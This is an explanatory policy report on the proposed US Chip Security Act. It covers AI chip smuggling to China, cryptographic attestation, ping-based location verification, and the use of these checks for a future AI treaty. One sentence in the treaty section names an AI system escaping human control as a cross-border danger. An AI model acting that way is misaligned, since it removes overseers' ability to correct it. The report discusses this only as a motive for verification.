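# Chip location mandates for export control and their value for verifying AI treaties

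## Export controls, chip smuggling and the idea of a testbed

A chip location mandate requires advanced AI chips sold abroad to have some means of showing where they are, or at least that nobody has moved them to a forbidden country. The United States has no such law yet. The Chip Security Act, which would create one, was still before Congress in early December 2026, with backing from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The bill's sponsors want to stop smuggling. Researchers who study international agreements on AI are also interested in it because, if rival states ever agree to limit what they do with AI, they will need ways to check on each other, and much of that checking may rely on the same chips.

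### AI chips and why governments control them

An AI chip is a processor designed for data centres and used to train or run large AI models. The best known are the American company Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer Blackwell family, which includes the B200 and B300. They descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images in gaming computers, and the industry still calls them GPUs. The export rules cover these specialised chips but not the standard cards in personal gaming computers, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Buyers mostly get the chips inside servers. Some servers hold only a handful of chips but weigh several thousand pounds and are as large as a refrigerator, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

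A large AI model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds as files, but computing power on this scale comes from machines that have to be built, shipped, housed and powered, so officials can at least hope to count them. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC in Taiwan making and packaging most of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing for keeping the controls, projected that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its output. Nvidia, however, maintains in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that Huawei's progress leaves Chinese buyers with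 no need to smuggle.

### How the controls work

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which sort controlled goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers chips, mainly according to their computing performance. A revision in October 2023 made the main test "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the strictest part of the category, and an H100 scores nearly 16,000. Category 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips, so that exporters can't avoid the rule by installing a chip in a server before selling it.

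A company that wants to ship one of these items to a restricted destination must apply to BIS for a licence, stating the quantity and the end user. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Its policy towards China varies by model. It bars the H100 and the Blackwell family and decides case by case on the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The conditions for the H200, which BIS announced in January 2026, include compliance procedures by the buyer and independent checks, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Sales to third countries had long been much easier, but GZERO Media reports that the government introduced new licensing requirements for several Southeast Asian countries in November 2026.

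Resales are harder to govern than the first sale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what later resellers do unless they have "knowledge" that a reseller means to divert the goods. They must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they cannot escape liability by avoiding the answers. Foreign resellers are also subject to American law, but punishing one may require an indictment and extradition, and tracing the goods through a foreign company's records may require its government's help. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology for this work. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

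### How chips reach China

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. It usually starts with a lawful sale. Customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or from resellers, who get their stock from a few large distributors. There are many resellers around the world, most of them small. Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or a shell company, a firm that exists mainly on paper, legally imports the GPUs into a third country such as Malaysia. Somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A consignment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

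In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men, including a co-founder of Super Micro. According to the indictment, an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. To satisfy inspectors, the accused allegedly set out non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move stickers from the real servers onto them. One of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In Taiwan, the authorities have accused nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which reached China; the paperwork listed Japan as the destination, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The Taiwanese group allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers, although Jensen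 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that such servers were too big to smuggle. These are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

A Chinese company that rents computing time from a data centre in Malaysia has not diverted any chips, since they stay in the data centre. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access.

### How many chips

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents because chips differ in performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers, divided by the H100's. The fullest public estimate of smuggling in this unit is Isabel Juniewicz's, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). She estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Her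 median is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The rest of the estimate comes from a model, and the range is wide because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected and how much of the hardware in the known cases reached China. By rough arithmetic from the same figures, smuggled chips could make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's total.

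Other counts differ partly because they measure other things. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024 and estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median near 140,000. C4ADS, a non-profit with mostly American government funding, used only trade records it could trace and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which is little guide to the total. A comparison of customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is more informative. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At the top end, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware converted this to 1.5 million B200s or about 2.1 million H200s by dividing by each chip's rated power. If the 1.5 gigawatts also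 include cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips is lower.

Nvidia says that diversion is negligible. After an Israeli security firm found 32 B300 chips on the network of the state-owned China Telecom, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that governments, researchers and the press had found little diversion, under half a percent judging by recent court cases. The spokesperson called the amount "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has, but did not say what the half percent is a share of. If it is a share of the "tens of millions" of GPUs that Nvidia counts in approved countries, it could still come to 100,000 chips or more, and court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. A third of China's total computing power is much more than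 "a drop in the bucket", and even the low end of Juniewicz's range is hard to reconcile with that description.

Nvidia has changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. Huang said in May 2025 that he had seen no evidence of diversion. In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators objected that Singapore had already been investigating at the time and that Malaysia's GPU imports had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year. In October 2026 Huang still claimed that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under criminal investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *I Counted Every One of Those Chips*. Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026) reports that on 3 December he told the committee under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, though he still did not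 think Megaspeed had done so. He said the smuggling occurred far down the resale chain, with "our customers’ customers’ customer".

### The key inside the chip

The hair dryer trick works because a serial number on a sticker is not part of the chip. Attestation replaces the sticker with a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key held inside the chip. Each chip has a different secret key, which is a long number, and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from it. To test a chip, a checker sends it a random number that has never been used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature, which the checker tests against the public key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip is switched on and has just replied. A recording of an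 earlier answer would fail because the number is new, and a dummy server would fail because it lacks the secret key. The chip can also sign a report on its own condition, such as which version of its built-in software is running.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the silicon itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. Someone with highly specialised tools might still extract it. Attestation does not work while chips are in transit, because a chip in a crate cannot reply. It also shows only which chip has replied, so the checker has to time the reply as well to learn roughly where the chip is.

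### Verifying a treaty

Treaty verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain why rivals might want it. Some dangers from advanced AI would cross borders, such as a system that helps terrorists make weapons of mass destruction or one that escapes human control. A state that restrains itself alone falls behind its competitors and may barely reduce the danger, because someone else can still cause the harm. Each state may therefore hold back only if it can see that the others do too. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe enough scare can make even bitter rivals cooperate quickly. No such agreement on AI exists, and they discuss what one would require.

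Suppose a rule required every new frontier model to pass certain safety tests before wide release. An inspector would have to check that a state had accurately reported which model it trained, on what data, and with what test results. The inspector would also have to confirm that the state had no undeclared computing, either in a hidden data centre or in a scattered stock of chips large enough to break the rule. Both tasks involve hardware, since work on this scale occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to make these checks, ranging from security features inside the chips and devices that tap the cables between them to interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. The methods that rely on technology still need a good deal of research before they could withstand a determined state's attempts to evade them.

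### Two theses

Diversion therefore matters to a future treaty as well as to today's export rules, because diverted chips are hard to trace or reclaim. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways of checking on exported chips, all meant to be workable within about a year. The methods include document audits, inspections, sudden requests to hand in a particular chip, and timing signed replies. They argue that using these methods to enforce export controls is an opportunity to test what broader AI agreements might later need, while catching smugglers in the meantime. In their view, export control is a testbed where engineers can find flaws and inspectors can gain practice, so that governments have working tools to choose from when they negotiate.

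The opposing thesis is that a state will not accept a tool built against it. An American location check exists to keep chips out of China. If the same device, with keys and software from the same American supplier, were later proposed as a neutral instrument of a treaty, China would have reason to remember its original purpose. Transformer reports a similar commercial worry, that a tracking mandate could lead foreign governments to distrust American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. It adds that the Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. Critics of location checks also recall the Clipper chip, an American proposal of the 1990s to build a government back door into encrypted communications. Supporters answer that a timed reply reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing. But even a location check that worked perfectly on exported chips could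 still be unacceptable in a treaty because of who built it and for what purpose.

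## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some check for diversion on exported AI chips. Lawmakers have rewritten the bill several times since May 2025 and had not released the final wording as of 4 December 2026. Unless another date is given, this section describes a complete text from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's main sponsor, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

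### Passage through Congress

Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) as a stand-alone bill on 15 May 2025. He and his seven original co-sponsors were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, lists one of the Democrats, Bill Foster of Illinois, as the bill's co-leader. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads a companion bill in the Senate. In August 2025 Huizenga turned the House bill into a draft amendment to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law.

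On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged the co-founder of Super Micro, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which is not counted. A counted vote of 42 to 0 is better supported, since it appears in both the official action line, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, and Huizenga's press release of the same day, *UNANIMOUS*.

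*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October. The House and Senate then had to agree on one text, and the administration usually lobbies for its last changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, backed by the White House, that removed a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American companies the right to buy AI chips before any were sold to China.

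In 2026, a scandal that briefly cost Jensen Huang his post at Nvidia strengthened the push for tighter controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers circulated revised wording for several chip bills in November, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence package. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Citing anonymous sources, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that the bills had gone through with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

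### Which chips, and what exporters would have to show

The requirement would apply to AI chips (export category 3A090), computers that contain them (4A090), equipment controlled for its encryption that also meets the AI-chip thresholds (5A002.z), and any "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It would cover only products that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. Ordinary central processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States would be exempt. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC would also be exempt, because the duties would fall on the company that designs a chip.

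Three kinds of transaction bring a chip under the rule: export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which means a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore seem to come under the rule only when someone re-exports or transfers them.

For each such product, the exporter would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Destinations of concern are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

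Showing that a chip is outside the listed countries is easier than showing where it is. An exporter who can prove that a server in Malaysia is not in China does not have to prove which building it is in. Moving the server to Thailand without permission could break the terms of the export licence, but the mechanism would not have to detect the move unless the Secretary had listed Thailand. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, described a stricter rule when she told reporters, in Eastland's account, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show its country of destination.

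### The timetable

Commerce would begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs on the day the Act became law. It would have 210 days to tell Congress which ones it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to issue a final rule and bring the requirement into force. If the President signed the defence bill in mid-December 2026, the deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. Commerce would have to consult chip companies, security specialists and academics. It would also have to explain how the rule applies in countries that have privacy laws or require data to stay within their borders, and be flexible where those laws call for a different approach.

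Two phrases limit how demanding the first rule could be. Commerce may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the Act becomes law, which excludes technology still in development at that time. The requirement also applies only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in Commerce's own report to Congress, so the rule would be weak if that report recommended little. The corresponding phrase in the committee's March version was "to the maximum extent practicable".

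Rehman (2026) criticises the bill as too slow in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, was writing about the March version, but the June text has the same one-year deadline. As Rehman notes, the deadlines are only upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

### Four kinds of accepted mechanism

The first kind is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because it doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice, and a customer who knows the date can prepare. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the accused allegedly had time to stage the site before the inspectors came. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

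A company can also comply by formally stating, at regular intervals, that it can account for all its chips. The June text calls this statement an "attestation", but it is unrelated to the cryptographic proof of the same name. The company must be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that is, or be one the Secretary considers reliable. An American company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The option suits large American cloud companies, which own and run data centres abroad and could satisfy the rule with paperwork.

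The third mechanism is "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A landmark server is a computer at a known place that times the chip's signed reply. The check must use secure software or firmware (the built-in software that controls a device).

The Secretary may accept any other mechanism, or a combination, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a little-known reseller in a country with a smuggling problem might have to install location software, while an American cloud company there might only have to file statements.

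The choice among these mechanisms greatly affects how useful export control would be as a testbed for treaty verification. Commerce could carry out the Act without ever timing a chip's reply. Audits would still give inspectors practice that a treaty body could use, but company statements would contribute very little because a rival state would have no reason to believe them.

### Records and later enhancements

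Commerce could keep a record of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current end user. It could demand information for the record from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security, which would help with resales. It could also verify ownership and location however it saw fit. Commerce would not have to do any of this, so a future Secretary could leave the record empty. The June text gives host countries no right to see the record.

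The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it may lawfully be, once they have had a reasonable time to check or repair it. This requirement would cover signs that someone had tampered with the chip or faked its replies. Companies would also eventually have to report a chip that merely stopped responding, even without evidence of smuggling.

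Within two years of the Act becoming law, and once a year for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess whether the mechanisms need enhancements. It would study ways to prevent tampering, their effect on a chip's performance, and whether they create new security weaknesses. It would also estimate the cost to an adversary of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. If Commerce found an enhancement worthwhile, it could, within two years of completing the assessment, require it for chips exported later. If the Act were signed in December 2026, the first required enhancements could arrive as late as December 2030.

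These studies might be more useful to treaty designers than the first rule, because a credible estimate of what it costs to fool a chip check on a large scale would help any government deciding whether to rely on one. Commerce would have to report the results to Congress in unclassified form, although it could put details in a classified annex.

### Limits on the mandate

The Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder a chip's functioning. The June text's examples are a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would make the chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

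These provisions are weaker than they may look to a foreign buyer. They govern how to read this Act and do not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under another law. A separate clause preserves the department's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export control law.

The hardware clause has changed in a way that helps location checks. The July and August 2025 drafts ruled out mandating any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which could arguably have excluded a check that depends on a chip's secret key. The June text rules out only a mandate that needs physical changes, so a check could use a key already in the chip.

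The Secretary could also waive any requirement of the Act, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, if foreign AI chips without such mechanisms became common enough to undercut American ones. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have not solved the problem. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would be hard to meet if Huawei stays as far behind Nvidia as the Council on Foreign Relations projected, but the text does not define how many foreign chips would be enough.

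### What changed after May 2025

The original House bill was shorter and stricter. The table compares it with the June 2026 amendment.

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
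| Reports of trouble | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip |
| Who supplies data for the record | Licence holders | Anyone involved, from designer to distributor |
| Subjects of the later study | Tampering, workload verification, and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Tampering, and other methods the Secretary chooses |
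| Mechanisms found appropriate in the study | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver for foreign competition | None | Available under the conditions above |

Workload verification means checking what kind of work a chip is doing, such as whether it is training a large model. One of the two studies dropped from the bill would have had Commerce examine it as a way to prevent unauthorised use. The other was about changing how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally, for example by slowing it down or switching it off.

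The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed rewrite from July 2025, dropped both studies. It also introduced the list of accepted mechanisms, the clause on kill switches and the first version of the waiver. Under that version, the Secretary could grant a waiver only after trying a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The next draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept these changes. In a note in that draft, the drafters asked what record Commerce was supposed to maintain.

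Another deletion, made after August 2025, removed an instruction for Commerce to look for mechanisms that would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate. A foreign government could reasonably have read that instruction as permission to use its chips for purposes far beyond export control. The aims listed in the June text are mostly about compliance, smuggling and American technological leadership.

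Workload verification would probably be more useful than location verification for a treaty on AI development, because the parties would want to know what each other's data centres are doing. Congress dropped the required study of workload verification, which made the mandate less intrusive for foreign customers but also less useful as preparation for such a treaty. Commerce could still study workload verification under the clause on other methods.

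### Industry objections and the supporters' reply

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other members of an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, led to the longer deadlines. No lawmaker has confirmed this, but in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill's text had benefited from "industry feedback" and the administration's technical advice.

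The clauses that lawmakers removed or added also suggest what worried the companies. A chip is harder to sell to a foreign government or bank if it reports on its owner's work or if someone else can slow it down. New remote functions can also give hackers a way in. The limits on kill switches and cybersecurity risks address these concerns, and the waiver addresses the fear of losing customers to foreign suppliers.

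Supporters reply that the requirement is practical. Nvidia privately told Foster, one of those supporters, that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own location software. The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. They may still be easy to evade, since a cooperative customer's use of the software reveals little about what a smuggler could do to it. Under the June text, a company could also comply through audits or formal statements, without tracking anything.

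Supporters also argue that better checks could make exports easier. The 2025 versions would have had Congress declare that security mechanisms might allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June text drops that declaration but would still require Commerce to tell Congress whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, gave a more combative reason, calling the bill part of "winning the AI Arms Race". The June amendment also includes a yearly report on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI. None of this would encourage China to see the resulting technology as neutral.

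The government's costs would be small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's version would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at $240,000 each per year. The total would be $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which in a typical year is about half a percent of BIS's requested budget. The office counted writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but did not mention visiting foreign data centres or maintaining a record of every exported chip. Ten people could not do much of either, so companies would presumably do most of the checking.

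The office also found that the cost to companies would stay below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. That finding excludes the cost of the chip security mechanisms. They would be conditions of an export licence, and the office did not count such conditions as a mandate because nobody has a right to a licence. It counted only a duty to provide information, which would fall on companies that are involved in the trade but do not need a licence.

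### How related bills would change the mandate

The defence package is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Sales rules affect how the Chip Security Act would work, because its mechanisms are meant to detect illegal diversion and some AI chips are in China legally. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. If a chip found in China is of a type that Commerce may license, someone has to check the licence to tell whether the chip was diverted illegally.

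If the AI Overwatch Act barred all sales of a chip model, any chip of that model in China would be evidence of a violation, at least if it had been exported after the ban took effect. Eastland writes that the ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.

The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Commerce took a first step toward this with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. Location checks can't enforce such a restriction, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same timed reply whoever is renting it. Enforcement would require information about customers and possibly about what they run on the chips, which is close to what Congress removed from the Chip Security Act.

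Foster has also planned a separate bill on operating licences for chips. If chips stopped working unless their licences were renewed, the exporting state could disable diverted chips as well as detect them. The Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require this kind of control.

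## How signal delay shows where a chip is

Ping-based location verification is the only mechanism named in the Chip Security Act that relies on neither an inspector nor a company's word. A trusted computer sends the chip a short message, known as a ping, and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be nearby if the answer comes back fast enough. Researchers also call this method delay-based location verification.

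Satellite navigation is more precise, but a GPS receiver calculates its position from radio signals that other people can imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites one such attack that cost about $200 and another in which researchers in Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS signals are also often too weak inside a data centre. An internet address is poor evidence too, since an owner can send traffic through a machine in another country. Rerouting traffic doesn't help against a timed check, because the detour makes the reply arrive later.

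### From challenge to distance

The trusted computer is the landmark server. It runs the attestation check described earlier and measures the time between sending the random number and receiving the chip's signature. Since the number is new each time, nobody can store the answer in advance on a machine closer to the landmark. The chip does not need an accurate clock of its own.

Most AI chips can't run this exchange over the internet by themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. An unsigned technical plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and drawing on interviews with seven academics, warns that this processor must not be able to copy the chip's key or use it remotely. In another design, the chip itself measures how far it is from well-known servers. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware for chips, said in Semiconductor Engineering's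 *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the operator of a private data centre could impersonate those servers. The chip would therefore also need cryptographic proof of the servers' identity.

The landmark converts the time into a distance with one formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling to the chip and back. Processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. The signal travels at about 300,000 km/s in a vacuum, the physical limit, and about 200,000 km/s in fibre-optic cable. Each millisecond of round-trip travel time therefore adds 150 km to the strict bound, or 100 km to the bound for fibre.

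The landmark should subtract only the shortest processing time the chip could need. If it allows one millisecond for signing and the chip needs only half of that, the strict bound comes out 75 km too short, and a chip could pass the check despite being farther away than the bound implies. Subtracting nothing is even safer, but it makes the circle larger.

Landmarks repeat the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keep the fastest result. Heavy network traffic can delay a reply, but no reply can arrive sooner than the distance allows, so the fastest is the most informative.

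### A chip that answers Singapore

Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, not counting processing time. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2, or 600 km, away. The south coast of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. Even China's outposts on disputed reefs in the South China Sea are more than 1,000 km away. The chip therefore can't be in China, whatever kind of cable or radio link carried its reply.

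Slower replies give weaker results:

| Round trip, less processing time | Strict bound | Bound for fibre | Could the chip be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if its link is faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

The 4-millisecond reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore. The chip could also be in Kuala Lumpur, only about 300 km away, or in Indonesia. That would still satisfy the June text of the Act, but not a licence that ties the chip to one building. The reply also does not show what the chip is computing.

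### Why a slow reply proves nothing by itself

A fast reply shows that the chip is close to the landmark, as long as the key is secure and the landmark is honest. A slow reply may come from a distant chip, but the delay may also come from a busy network, a server that was slow to pass the message on, or a roundabout route. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than about 133 milliseconds does not rule out any location.

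A missing reply is just as ambiguous. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, or stored in a warehouse. Company firewalls usually block pings from outside, so even an honest owner has to change the network settings before the check works.

The method can therefore show that a chip is somewhere permitted, but it cannot prove that the owner broke the rules. CNAS describes it as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China. A regulator could require regular proof as a condition of export and investigate owners who fail to provide it. The unsigned plan recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist.

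This also limits what a smuggler can gain by delaying a reply on purpose. The delay enlarges the circle in which the chip might be, which makes the chip harder to clear. Deliberate delays matter more when a regulator estimates a chip's location by combining the circles from several landmarks. IAPS treats this as a separate and much harder problem, because selective delays can shift the estimate by hundreds of kilometres.

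### How close the landmarks must be

IAPS illustrates the method with measured delays between data centres in Japan and China. A signal from a machine in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, which at the speed of light in fibre puts the machine within 933 km. IAPS concludes that a chip with this result is very unlikely to be in China. A signal from a machine in Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts it only within 4,848 km. That delay would not rule out a location in China, so an investigator would have reason to look further.

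The Tokyo result depends on the speed chosen. At 300,000 km/s the bound grows to 1,400 km, slightly more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, and the reply no longer rules out China. The fibre bound assumes that nobody has a faster link, such as a radio or laser connection. The strict bound doesn't need that assumption, but many chips whose owners report their locations truthfully would fail it. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

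The unsigned plan suggests having landmarks ping one another across known distances to build a curve of how far a signal usually travels in a given time. About 95 percent of the measurements fall within the curve, so in about one case in twenty the machines are farther apart than it allows. A regulator who uses it loses the certainty of the physical limit but gets fewer false alarms.

Adding landmarks helps without this trade-off. A server in Tokyo would get a much faster reply from a Tokyo chip than the one in Osaka did, and could probably clear the chip even under the strict bound. IAPS estimates that at most several dozen landmarks would be needed worldwide just to show that chips are outside restricted countries. A few would be enough for all of South America or Australia, which are far from any such country, but in East Asia a single landmark might cover only one large city.

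Locations close to a border are the hardest to verify. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk can rule out Kaliningrad under the strict bound only if the reply arrives within about 0.67 milliseconds, including any processing time that the landmark can't safely subtract.

Locating a chip more precisely takes many more landmarks. The unsigned plan cites a European study that was accurate to about 100 km with 80 landmarks, and an American study that needed 450 for similar precision. The Act would not require such precision, but a regulator looking for a missing chip would benefit from it.

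### The H100 prototype and the dispute over feasibility

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype of the method on Nvidia's H100, without giving figures for its accuracy. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, also mentions a demonstration on H100s. The prototype is evidence that an existing chip can answer a timed challenge without new hardware, but it doesn't show that the system could handle millions of chips or withstand a smuggler who tries to cheat it. Nvidia's location software works on the same principle.

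In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster says Nvidia gave a private assurance that chip tracking is feasible, but only orally.

Researchers have published ways of locating computers by network delay since at least 2001, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies already use pings to check where they store data. But the method is largely untested against smugglers and states. Most of the academic work that IAPS reviewed assumes an opponent like a cloud company that quietly moves its customers' files to a cheaper country. A smuggling network has much more to gain by cheating, and a state can spend far more on it.

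### Costs

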